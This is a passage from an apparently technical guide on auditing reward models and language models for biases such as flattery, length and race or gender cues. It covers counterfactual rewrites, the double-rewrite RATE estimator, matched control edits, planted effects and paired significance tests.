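Heckman and Siegelman noted another problem with live testers. The Urban Institute, a research organisation that ran several prominent hiring audits, told its testers in training about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". Testers who expect discrimination may unintentionally behave in interviews in ways that produce it. Researchers answered this criticism by switching to paper applications, which removed testers' behaviour from the audit.

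Using a rewriter reintroduces a form of the problem, because the instruction names the feature and the rewriter may exaggerate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues seem to have foreseen this, since they told their rewriter not to be "over the top" when adding flattery. Exaggeration can reverse the result. If a reward model gives higher scores to mild praise but lower scores to gushing, an audit that uses only gushing responses will miss the preference that matters in practice. A fixed phrase, a rule, or a human editor who doesn't know what the audit is testing avoids this.

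### One feature, many wordings

Even a perfectly controlled edit tests only one way of expressing the feature. Yang and colleagues call every edit to a text a compound treatment because it combines the variable of interest with the particular words that express it. A patient's gender, for example, can appear in a pronoun, a title or an explicit statement. An audit's result can be called "the effect of gender" only if all of these have the same effect, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance.

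If they differ, the audit estimates an average that depends on how often each wording appears:

$$\bar{\tau} = \sum_v p_v\,\tau_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pairs that use wording $v$ and $\tau_v$ is the effect of that wording. Suppose "Great question!" adds 0.3 to the score, "You're right" adds 0.1, and praising the user's brilliance takes off 0.4. A rewriter that uses them in 70%, 20% and 10% of pairs gives an average of +0.19. One that uses them in 20%, 20% and 60% gives −0.16. The two audits disagree about whether the reward model favours flattery, though both measured their own pairs correctly.

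Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to test whether different cues for the same race or gender lead to the same conclusions. They studied language models that answer questions, not reward models, but the comparison has the same design. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else had broken the law, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They signalled race through a first name, dialect, an earlier conversation with a user from the group, or an explicit statement. They ran the prompts on Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

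For each cue, they recorded how the answer to every prompt changed from the answer without a cue, then correlated these changes across cues. Different lists of names for the same racial group correlated at about 0.99. Names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84, but dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49. Cues of the same type correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users, while different types of cue for the same group correlated at 0.66. The answers therefore depended more on how a prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled.

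Part of that contrast comes from the design. Prompts with Black names and prompts with white names both contain a short note about the user, which the baseline prompt lacks. Any effect of the note itself raises the correlation between the two groups, just as the mere presence of a name lowered Qwen's scores.

Direct comparisons between the groups avoid this problem for names, since both prompts contain the note, but they still gave unstable results. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps of opposite sign, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. The count was the same for gender. An audit that used a single cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but an auditor with only one cue could not have detected the disagreement.

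Dialect departed from the majority most often, and it also changes the text most, because it rewrites the request itself. Tonneau and colleagues had no matching white dialect, so they compared it with standard English. The type of cue accounted for 45% of the variation in the prompts' reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task.

When the researchers asked OLMo2-7B to guess the user's race, it never identified anyone as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of either other model. Grammar and vocabulary can evidently affect a model's output even when the model makes no detectable inference about race. Similarly, a reward model could respond to the exclamation marks in a flattering response and not to the praise.

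Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, warn that an audit using one name per group can't separate the effect of that name from the effect of the group, so they used two. They also suggest that an explicit label may trigger a guarded answer that a less direct cue would not, because developers train models to respond carefully to race and sex. Blatant flattery may similarly be a poor test of a reward model trained to penalise it.

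Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with compound treatments. The auditor can narrow the claim to one precise wording, show that the effect is stable across several wordings, or report an average and state what it averages over. For most audits, testing several wordings is worth the extra work, since it only requires more edits of responses the auditor already has. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue separately, along with the range across cues, instead of combining them into one figure.

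### Two sample pairs taken apart

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate each feature with a pair of answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" The plain version for length is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The plain version for sycophancy is "Exercise provides multiple health benefits as shown by research". The table lists what changed when they added each feature.

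| Property | Length pair | Sycophancy pair |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 to 41 | 9 to 24 |
| Sentences | 1 in both | 1 to 2 |
| Facts added | Aerobic exercise, with jogging and cycling as examples; at least 30 minutes a day; resistance training for muscles; cortisol | None |
| Facts lost or altered | "Reduces stress" becomes lower levels of a hormone linked to stress | The appeal to research disappears, and so does the claim of "multiple" benefits |
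| Certainty | "Improves" becomes "may experience" | "Provides" benefits becomes "perfectly" matches "optimal" outcomes |
| Vocabulary | "Strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification" | "Health benefits" becomes "optimal health outcomes" |
| Tone | Stiffer and more formal | Praise, direct address, an exclamation mark, "absolutely" and "truly" |
| Start of the answer | From the first word to the 21st | From the first sentence to the second |

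The longer answer contains practical information that the short one lacks, so a reward model might score it higher for good reason. It is also harder to read. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the length of sentences and words, is about 30, compared with about 17 for the short answer. Its opening, "While engaging in", is slightly muddled because it suggests that the benefits arrive during the exercise. A lower score could reflect this muddle, the hedging or the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues also audit jargon as a separate feature, so pairs like this one would count part of jargon's effect under length.

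The sycophancy pair has a more basic flaw. The user's question doesn't express an opinion, so the flattering version has nothing to agree with and praises the question instead. It also drops the appeal to research that was the plain version's only support, exaggerates a modest claim, and more than doubles the length. If a reward model scored it lower, the auditor could not tell whether the flattery, the exaggeration or the missing appeal to research was responsible. If the model scored it higher, the extra length could easily be the reason instead of the flattery.

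These samples are illustrations, and the audited pairs may have been cleaner. For the sycophancy audit, the researchers used questions that did state an opinion. Still, the samples show how many properties a single instruction can change at once, even in answers of one or two sentences.

### What to measure on both versions

Tonneau and colleagues advise auditors to check three things before drawing conclusions from a cue: how strongly it signals the group, what linguistic features it introduces, and what other social traits it suggests. An auditor of a reward model can do the equivalent by measuring the properties below in both versions of every pair and averaging the differences. Consistent differences matter most because they bias the average. Reading a few dozen pairs in full also helps, since a checklist covers only the properties someone has thought of.

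Whether a difference is a fault depends on whether the auditor wants to measure the direct or the total effect. The auditor needs further edits, including control edits, to find out how much each property changes the score, because the measurements don't show this.

| Property | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Strength of the target feature | Have people who don't know the purpose of the audit rate it in each version; look for edits that are barely noticeable or exaggerated |
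| Length | Count words and sentences |
| Facts | List the claims in each version and mark those added, lost or altered |
| Correctness | Check the final answer and every altered claim |
| Certainty | Count hedges such as "may" and intensifiers such as "absolutely" |
| Vocabulary | Compare reading levels and count technical terms |
| Tone | Count compliments, exclamation marks and uses of "you" |
| Layout | Compare lists, headings, bold text, line breaks and spacing |
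| Directness | Count the words before the answer begins |
| Fit with the prompt | Check that each version stays on topic and obeys any limit on length or format |
| Fluency | Look for grammatical errors, repetition and contradictions between the edit and the rest of the response |

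## Correcting for rewriting errors

Measuring both versions of a pair shows which off-target changes the rewriter made but doesn't undo them, and better instructions prevent only some of them. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), who train reward models on rewritten answers in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use approximate counterfactuals because they consider perfect textual ones intractable. Reber and colleagues also expect the rewriter to make errors, but their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), compares two rewritten versions of a response with each other, instead of one with the original, so that the errors can cancel.

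### One rewrite and two

The auditor first labels each response in a set as having or lacking the target feature. The goal is to estimate the average treatment effect (ATE), the effect of the feature alone on the reward. Reber and colleagues also define this effect for two subsets of the responses. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) measures how much reward the responses with the feature would lose without it, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) measures how much the responses lacking the feature would gain from it. The two can differ, since a compliment may add more to a curt answer than to a warm one. A developer who worries that training will add flattery to plain responses should care most about the ATU.

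$\text{Re}_1(y)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that has the feature, and $\text{Re}_0(y)$ is one that lacks it. The obvious estimate compares each original with one rewrite. RATE rewrites that rewrite again to reverse the change, then compares the two rewrites.

| Original response | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | $r(y) - r(\text{Re}_0(y))$ | $r(\text{Re}_1(\text{Re}_0(y))) - r(\text{Re}_0(y))$ |
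| Lacks the feature | $r(\text{Re}_1(y)) - r(y)$ | $r(\text{Re}_1(y)) - r(\text{Re}_0(\text{Re}_1(y)))$ |

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews, where the target feature is starting with a vowel. The reward model gave −7.6 to a review full of typos that began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, "Great to see some of my favorite stars", but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that the model penalizes opening vowels. When GPT-4o then restored the opening "It was great" and kept the correct spelling, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0.

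A second review, with no typos, began "My girlfriend". The rewriter changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". The method relies on both rewrites containing the same unwanted change, as they do here. The three scores were −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so the estimated effect is 0 with one rewrite and −0.1 with two.

When the rewriter corrects typos, it raises the score of the version it produces. With only one rewrite, this makes the feature's estimated effect too low for originals that have the feature, because the rewrite removes it, and too high for originals that lack it, because the rewrite adds it. These errors would cancel in the overall average if both groups were the same size and had equally many typos, but in these reviews only one group had typos.

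The full procedure has five steps:

1. Rewrite each response to reverse the feature, telling the rewriter to change nothing else.
2. Rewrite the result to reverse the feature again.
3. Score both rewrites with the reward model. The score of the original plays no part in the estimate.
4. For each response, subtract the score of the rewrite without the feature from the score of the rewrite with it.
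5. Average the differences over the responses that originally had the feature for the ATT, over those that lacked it for the ATU, and over all of them for the ATE.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. They divide the properties of a response into the target feature $w$, the properties $z$ that rewriting never alters (such as the language), and the properties $\xi$ that it may alter (such as the spelling).

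The first assumption is that rewriting errors do not depend on the direction of the edit. Whether the rewriter adds the feature or removes it, the altered properties $\xi$ of the result follow the same distribution. A rewriter that always corrects typos satisfies this. The second assumption is that the errors have an additive effect on the score:

$$r(x, y) = g(x, w, z) + h(x, \xi)$$

A typo must then cost the same number of points whether or not the response has the target feature.

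The proof takes one line. Let $\xi_1$ be the altered properties of the rewrite with the feature and $\xi_0$ those of the rewrite without it. The difference between the two scores is

$$g(x, 1, z) - g(x, 0, z) + h(x, \xi_1) - h(x, \xi_0)$$

Under the first assumption, the two $h$ terms have the same average, so they cancel, leaving only the effect of the feature. By the theorem, the estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased if scores are also bounded and the responses are drawn independently from a population that includes responses with and without the feature. Their typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses.

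Reber and colleagues say that nobody should expect in advance that imperfect rewrites can yield a causal effect, and that the proof of this theorem shows only that they can under some conditions.

### Tests with known answers

In the vowel experiment, where the right answer is close to zero, more typos pushed both the naive and single-rewrite estimates further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

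The correction doesn't require the rewriter to fix every typo. In one review, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence, and both rewrites kept later typos such as "aMny ealry reviewers". ArmoRM, another public reward model, scored the original at 0.0520, the first rewrite at 0.0618 and the second at 0.0620. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −0.0098, while comparing the second rewrite with the first gives +0.0002.

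The second experiment measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier's output, an effect that should also be close to zero. The researchers drew eleven samples of about 9,000 reviews each, with an increasing correlation between length and sentiment. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, while in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. Both rewriting methods estimated an effect near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew, and the double-rewrite estimate did not.

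In a third test, the true effect was unknown. The researchers estimated how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness in 5,148 responses, while making helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex as well. This correlation should not change the true effect. The naive estimate rose as the correlation increased, but the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed roughly constant, with the double rewrite's varying least.

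These tests give good evidence that the double rewrite removes errors that depend on the state of the originals, but much less evidence that it removes errors that depend on the direction of the edit. Typo correction is the same in both directions, so the first experiment satisfies the first assumption almost by design. In the second experiment, the rewriter probably added content when it lengthened reviews, but extra facts should have little effect on a sentiment classifier. An error that adds the same amount to every estimate would also leave all three graphs flat.

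### Errors that survive the second rewrite

Suppose the rewriter makes different errors when it adds the feature than when it removes it. Let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the distributions of the altered properties in the two cases. The $h$ terms then have different averages, and the estimate is off by

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P_1}\big[h(x, \xi)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P_0}\big[h(x, \xi)\big]$$

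This is the mean score of the errors made while adding the feature minus the mean score of those made while removing it.

Suppose an audit is meant to measure the effect of length alone. The rewriter shortens a long response without removing any facts, then lengthens it again and adds facts that raise the reward by 0.3. Only the longer rewrite contains the new facts, so comparing the two rewrites leaves the full 0.3 in the estimated effect of length.

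For a response that starts out short, the result depends on whether the second rewrite keeps the facts that the first one added while lengthening it. If the second rewrite cuts them along with the extra words, the 0.3 remains in the estimate. If it keeps them, both versions contain them and their effect cancels. In that case the estimated ATT is 0.3 too high and the ATU is correct, so an audit with equal numbers of long and short originals overstates the ATE by 0.15. The formula gives the full 0.3 because the first assumption treats each rewrite's errors as independent of errors already in the text, but real rewriters often carry earlier errors over.

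Errors can also accumulate. If every rewrite makes the prose a little blander and takes 0.1 off the score, a text rewritten twice loses 0.2 and a text rewritten once loses 0.1. This lowers the estimated ATT by 0.1 and raises the estimated ATU by 0.1. These errors cancel in the ATE only if the treated and untreated groups are equally large. A gap between the ATT and the ATU may reflect a real difference, but accumulated errors could also cause it, so it is a good reason to read some of the pairs.

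*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) provides direct evidence that rewriting errors depend on the direction of the edit. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tested language models that screen job applicants and decide on loans and university admissions. They had a rewriter lengthen and shorten résumés, and examined 40 pairs line by line. When lengthening a résumé, the rewriter invented achievements, such as a cloud migration that reduced "operational downtime by 30%". The longer versions gained 58 lines of achievements and 133 of duties. The shorter versions lost 18 lines of achievements and 104 of duties, and in three cases a whole job disappeared. Length changed by an average of +4.9% in the longer versions and −34.9% in the shorter ones.

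He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions more generally in *RewardExplainer*. They took 50 pairs of responses, had GPT-5-mini add or remove particular behaviours, and asked two language models to rate from 1 to 10 how well each edit changed the behaviour and nothing else. Additions averaged 9.38 and 9.44 from the two judges, while removals averaged 7.97 and 8.43. One judge was GPT-5-mini and the other came from the same developer, and a lower rating doesn't show how far the errors moved the reward. But the assumption that errors are the same in both directions looks doubtful as a general rule.

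Removals improved when He and colleagues first had a model find the exact words that expressed the behaviour and then showed the rewriter those words as the place to edit. Ratings rose to 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals with the first judge, and to 9.49 and 9.19 with the second. Part of the gain may come from filtering, because the procedure also discarded behaviours that did not clearly distinguish the two responses.

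The samples in Reber and colleagues' paper show several failures. The scores in this table are from ArmoRM, and the last two columns give the effect each method would calculate from that response alone.

| Response and feature | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect, one rewrite | Effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of hit songs, made unhelpful and then helpful | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.068 | +0.043 | +0.009 |
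| Summary of anxiety treatments, made unhelpful and then helpful | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |
| Popular vegetables, made negative and then positive | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.107 | +0.019 | +0.018 |
| Why people shake their limbs after stretching, made longer and then shorter | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |

The song list originally named five songs with their artists and chart positions. The unhelpful version was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When GPT-4o was asked to make this helpful again, it added a friendly phrase but no songs, because the first rewrite had removed their names. The summary of anxiety treatments became "There are pills and talking", and the second rewrite replied to this sentence as though a user had sent it. Neither response became helpful again, so the double rewrite compares two unhelpful answers and makes helpfulness appear to have almost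 no effect on reward. The single rewrite is probably more accurate here. The same problem can arise with any feature whose removal deletes content.

The vegetable response originally called six vegetables "popular choices", and the first rewrite changed this to "unpopular choices". The new wording is negative, but it is presumably also false. The second rewrite restored the praise. Because the falsehood was added and removed together with the target feature, neither method can separate their effects.

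The stretching answer is harder to judge. The original had a clumsy sentence and a leftover placeholder for a web link. The first rewrite smoothed the sentence but kept the placeholder. The second removed the placeholder and is about a fifth shorter than the original. The comparison using one rewrite suggests that ArmoRM favours the longer answer. The comparison using both suggests the opposite, but it includes the loss of the placeholder. A single response proves little, and such accidents may average out over thousands of responses.

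Some responses have no clear value of the feature. In a neutral question about folding clothes, two rewrites for sentiment changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases, and used only datasets in which the feature made sense throughout.

### When errors interact with the feature

The second assumption can fail even if the rewriter makes identical errors in both directions. Suppose the target feature is a formal tone, which adds 0.4 to the score of an answer without typos. A typo lowers the score by 0.2 in a casual answer but by 0.5 in a formal one, where it looks more out of place. In an answer that contains a typo, a formal tone adds only 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1. The rewriter corrects the typo in both versions, so the double rewrite estimates the effect as 0.4.

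The 0.4 is correct for text without typos, but the originals had typos. In general, the double rewrite estimates the feature's effect in responses that have already been rewritten. This matters only if additivity fails, in which case the estimate may not apply to what a policy writes. Policies seldom make typos, so in this example 0.4 may be the more useful number. For a policy that writes in clipped notes, an estimate from GPT-4o's polished paragraphs is a weaker guide. The human votes that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected have the same limit, because people judged the double-rewritten pairs.

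### Checking with several rewriters

Wang and colleagues made their final pairs with three rewriters from different developers: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. If the reward model gives higher reward to a feature whichever rewriter adds it, the cause is less likely to be one rewriter's quirk. The reward differences from the three rewriters were positively correlated across pairs.

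This check was particularly useful in their study because they didn't use double rewrites. Their definition compares two rewrites of the same original, one with the feature and one without. To save money, they used the original as the version without it, since most originals lacked the features they were testing. If a rewriter also polished the text while adding a feature, the effect of the polishing could be mistaken for the reward model's preference for that feature. To guard against this, they told the rewriters to leave mistakes and other flaws alone unless the edit required changing them.

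They also checked how often the feature was present before and after rewriting. Most of their 17 features appeared in fewer than 10% of originals and more than 95% of rewrites. The worst case was long, multi-sentence bullets in ideas for TikTok videos, which rose only from 29.7% to 77.3%, so the average reward difference captures roughly half of that feature's effect.

Agreement between rewriters doesn't rule out shared errors. Any language model that lengthens an answer is likely to add facts, and if three models all do this, they will agree on an effect that isn't due to length. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a related result about panels of language-model judges. In a simple model where every judge's score mixes true quality with an irrelevant trait, no number of scores reveals which part is which, because exchanging the two would produce the same data. They therefore edit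 the irrelevant trait and see which scores change, which also requires good pairs. When they asked for a more concise text, they told the rewriter to preserve the claims, sentiment and numbers, and used a program to discard pairs that failed its checks. Their analysis requires the remaining errors to be small relative to the effect under study.

### Asking a judge about the pairs

Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how cleanly each pair isolated the intended feature, from 1 (not a valid counterfactual) to 5 (only the feature changes). They sampled up to 100 pairs per feature and kept a feature if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. This filter removed 235 of 556 features, or 42%. For hiring, the filter removed 167 of 257, because changing a résumé's structure often changes its substance.

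The judge caught many of the problems that a careful reader would. It flagged, for example, an edit meant to raise the prestige of an applicant's university that had replaced a two-year degree from a community college with a bachelor's degree from Harvard. The three ways of varying résumé length and wordiness all failed, with 10%, 28% and 48% of pairs acceptable. By contrast, adding or removing "(he/him)" after a name passed every time.

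One of the researchers independently rated 75 of the pairs and came within one point of the judge on 80% of them. This is moderate agreement, since the sample had equal numbers of pairs at each of the judge's five ratings and random ratings would have come within one point 52% of the time. A one-point disagreement can also change whether a pair counts as acceptable, because the cutoff is between 3 and 4.

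A feature can pass the check with up to a quarter of its pairs confounded, and those pairs still bias the average reward difference. If a feature fails, the audit has no result for it, and the model may still have the bias. For hiring, almost two-thirds of the features on the list failed.

The judge's instructions also have to match the effect the auditor wants to measure. Arcuschin and colleagues told their judge to accept any change the feature directly entails. An auditor who wants the total effect of length might count extra examples as entailed, while one who wants the direct effect must tell the judge to reject them.

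Wang and colleagues showed a language model the original and the rewrite without naming the target feature, and asked it what had changed. A second model compared each guess with the target feature and nearly always judged that they matched. This shows that the target feature was the most noticeable difference, though a less noticeable change could still have affected the score.

### Comparing scores after a round trip

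If the rewriter changed only the target feature, rewriting a response twice in opposite directions would leave its score unchanged. Reber and colleagues compared ArmoRM's scores for original and twice-rewritten responses, using sentiment as the target feature in a public set of assistant dialogues, and the distribution had visibly shifted. The rewriter had therefore changed something else that affects the reward model's scores. This check takes almost no extra work, because anyone who uses the double rewrite already has the responses and needs only to score the originals.

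The comparison should be response by response, since gains in some responses can hide losses in others. A large drop, such as the song list's fall from 0.102 to 0.068, can show that the first rewrite destroyed content.

An unchanged score after the round trip does not rule out bias in the estimate. The round trip detects errors that remain after both rewrites, such as corrected typos, but the double rewrite already cancels most of these. It misses errors that the second rewrite reverses. The vegetable response's score barely changed, from 0.109 to 0.107, even though the comparison in between was between a true statement and a false one. Likewise, if lengthening adds facts and shortening removes them, the round trip shows no error and the estimate keeps the full bias.

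The auditor has to compare the two rewrites directly to find these errors, because the estimate uses those rewrites. They can count the facts, hedges and formatting in each, separately for responses that started with the feature and those that started without it, to see whether the rewriter behaves differently in the two directions.

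## Adding control edits and statistical tests

Even a careful rewriter makes some off-target changes, and a reward model's score may change with almost any change in wording. An auditor who sees the score move after adding flattery therefore needs to know how far it would have moved after an edit unrelated to flattery. A control edit provides this comparison by changing about as much text as the target edit while leaving the target feature unchanged.

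### Swapped genders and reworded sentences

Yang and colleagues found that this comparison can change an audit's conclusion. They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis, swapped the gendered words, and gave both versions to an 8-billion-parameter language model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions, which would look like evidence of gender bias without a control. When they kept the gender and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The gap is about seven questions, and a gap at least that large would occur 27% of the time if gender swaps had no more effect than paraphrases (p = 0.27).

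A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers about half as often, on 7.4% of questions after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. This 1.4-point difference is less likely to be chance (p = 0.04), so the larger model probably does respond to gender, though the effect is much smaller than the raw 7.4%.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the target edit. The language model Llama 3.1 8B reversed its advice on whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), and in 14% when they changed 60%. A heavy paraphrase can therefore hide the effect of a light target edit, and a light one can make the effect of a heavy target edit look like bias.

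To match each paraphrase to its target edit, Yang and colleagues counted the tokens that the target edit inserted, deleted or replaced, and divided by the length of the original. They then gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase whose share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target edit's. If it failed, they kept the closest attempt that changed less than the target edit. In one patient's message about arm pain, swapping the gender changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". Matching worked well for target edits of up to 5% of the text, where 153 of 157 paraphrases were within the margin. Above 20%, only 43 of 196 were, and the rest changed too little of the text, by 27 percentage points on average.

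Yang and colleagues used this method to recheck a study based on MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. The study had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the writing more hesitant or more colourful. They then asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care and compared the answers on five measures. Only 5 of the 120 tests showed a larger effect than the matched paraphrases, all for colourful language on the smaller model. These 5 effects may be slightly inflated, because some of the paraphrases matched to colourful language changed the text far too little. With only 100 patients, the other 115 tests could easily have missed a small effect.

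The choice of control mattered a great deal. When the control edit only added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment", hesitant and colourful writing both seemed to have clear effects, because those edits changed far more text than the control did.

Repeating the same prompt cannot replace a control edit. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 showed no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Repetition would be even less informative for reward models, which give the same text almost exactly the same score every time.

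### Size and direction

None of the five measures in the MedPerturb tests records the direction in which an answer moved. The same limitation matters in another reanalysis, which uses DiscrimEval, a set of hypothetical decisions about people. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" from Llama 3.1 70B by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes moved the answers significantly further than matched paraphrases did. Paraphrases can move answers a long way without favoring either answer overall, by pushing some decisions strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". The null result therefore shows that the demographic changes did not have unusually large effects, but it doesn't rule out a consistent preference for one group.

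Yang and colleagues did test direction on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether the subject of each of 4,472 biographies was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 relative to a paraphrase, far more than chance could explain. Half of the swaps went from woman to man, so any effect common to all swaps cancelled out. Swaps changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the model strongly favored one answer for most biographies. An auditor who counted only changed answers would have concluded that the model was almost unbiased.

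The paper does not test reward models, but the method carries over easily because a reward model's score already has a direction. Let $T(y)$ be response $y$ after the target edit and $C(y)$ the same response after the control edit. The effect that remains after subtracting the control is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,T(y)) - r(x,y)) - (r(x,C(y)) - r(x,y))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,T(y)) - r(x,C(y))\big]$$

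Suppose adding flattery raises the score by 0.9 on average, and an edit of the same size that adds no flattery raises it by 0.6, perhaps because the rewriter tidies the prose in every edit. Only the remaining 0.3 can then be attributed to flattery.

If the control edits instead move the score by 0.6 but raise it as often as they lower it, their average effect is zero, and subtracting it leaves the full 0.9. An auditor who compared only the sizes of the changes would get 0.3 in both cases. If the target edit moves the score by 0.9 but raises it as often as it lowers it, the model is sensitive to flattery but has no overall preference for it.

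The subtraction assumes that both edits bring the same incidental changes and that their effects are additive. If the rewriter tidies less when it is also adding praise, subtracting the full 0.6 removes too much. A paraphrase can also make a response clearer or clumsier, and a good reward model's score should reflect that. The auditor should therefore read some of the control pairs as well as the target pairs.

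### Control edits and double rewrites

The original's score cancels in the equation above, so a signed comparison with a control edit, like a double rewrite, compares two texts that have been through the rewriter. For responses that start without the feature, both methods estimate how much reward the feature would add.

Double rewrites and control edits handle errors differently. In a double rewrite, an error that both versions share, such as the "ex-girlfriend" in the film review, cancels exactly. Target and control edits start separately from the original, so their errors cancel only on average. But the control edit does better when removing the feature destroys content. For example, a paraphrase of the list of hit songs would have kept the titles that the double rewrite lost.

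A double rewrite can't show whether a reward model is more sensitive to flattery than to ordinary rewording, because it includes no ordinary rewording. Testing that requires comparing the size of flattery's effect on the score with that of a control edit that only rewords the response. An auditor can also combine the two methods by having the rewriter paraphrase a response twice without changing the feature, then comparing the two paraphrases' scores. The differences should average near zero, and their spread shows how much noise the rewriter adds.

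Neither method separates length from the facts that a rewriter adds while lengthening a response. An ordinary paraphrase adds no facts, however many words it changes. The auditor would need a more specific control, such as an edit that adds the same facts to the response without lengthening it.

### Planting an effect to find

An audit may find no bias because the model is unbiased or because the method cannot detect the bias. Yang and colleagues tested whether their method could detect an effect by swapping a patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. This confirms that the method can detect a very large effect, but it is little evidence of whether it can detect small ones.

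Auditors can learn more by planting an effect, which means adding a bias of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five language models judge job, loan and emergency-care applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They then planted disparities in the emergency-care rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered those disparities.

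| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted values well, but the analysis couldn't distinguish the two smallest from zero. The published disparity they most wanted to rule out in rankings was only 0.067 positions, so their null result for emergency care is weak evidence against a disparity of that size, as they acknowledge.

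For hiring, they collected more rankings and ran an equivalence test. In this test, the auditor decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, and rules out an effect that large only if the whole 90% confidence interval is closer to zero. The test put any penalty for Black applicants at no more than 0.052 positions, below the threshold of 0.067. A developer who wants to say that a reward model has no length bias needs this kind of result, because a p-value above 0.05 can simply mean that there were too few pairs.

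How the auditor plants the bias determines what the check covers. Adding 0.5 to the score of every version labelled as flattering tests only the statistics. Having a separate detector add 0.5 whenever a text contains flattery is better, because this also tests whether the rewriter added or removed it. Wang and colleagues studied long TikTok bullets, which were often already in the original or missing from the rewrite. If a detector added 0.5 for that feature, an audit would recover only about 0.24. Wang and colleagues did plant bonuses for features such as opening with "Sure", but they were checking whether their search would propose the feature, not whether the paired comparison would measure it.

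The most complete check is to plant the bias in the preference data and train a reward model on it, but then the auditor no longer knows exactly how large the learned bias should be.

An auditor can also test an edit that should have no effect. Yang and colleagues made patients one year older and again asked whether they were male. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth had a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. One such result among five tests is not alarming, but it shows why a single p-value slightly under the threshold is weak evidence of bias.

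### Testing the pairs

Let $d_i$ be the reward difference in pair $i$, or the score of the target version minus that of the control version if the audit uses control edits. With $N$ pairs, a paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps because the two versions of a response usually get similar scores. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 across responses and a correlation of 0.98 within pairs. The differences then have a standard deviation of only 0.4, and about 125 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 at the usual 5% threshold. With unrelated responses, the auditor would need about 6,300 in each group.

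Matching helps less reliably in field studies, where the outcome is usually yes or no. Employers who call both applicants or neither provide no evidence about which one they prefer. The power of a matched test therefore depends on how many employers treat the two differently, and few did in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study.

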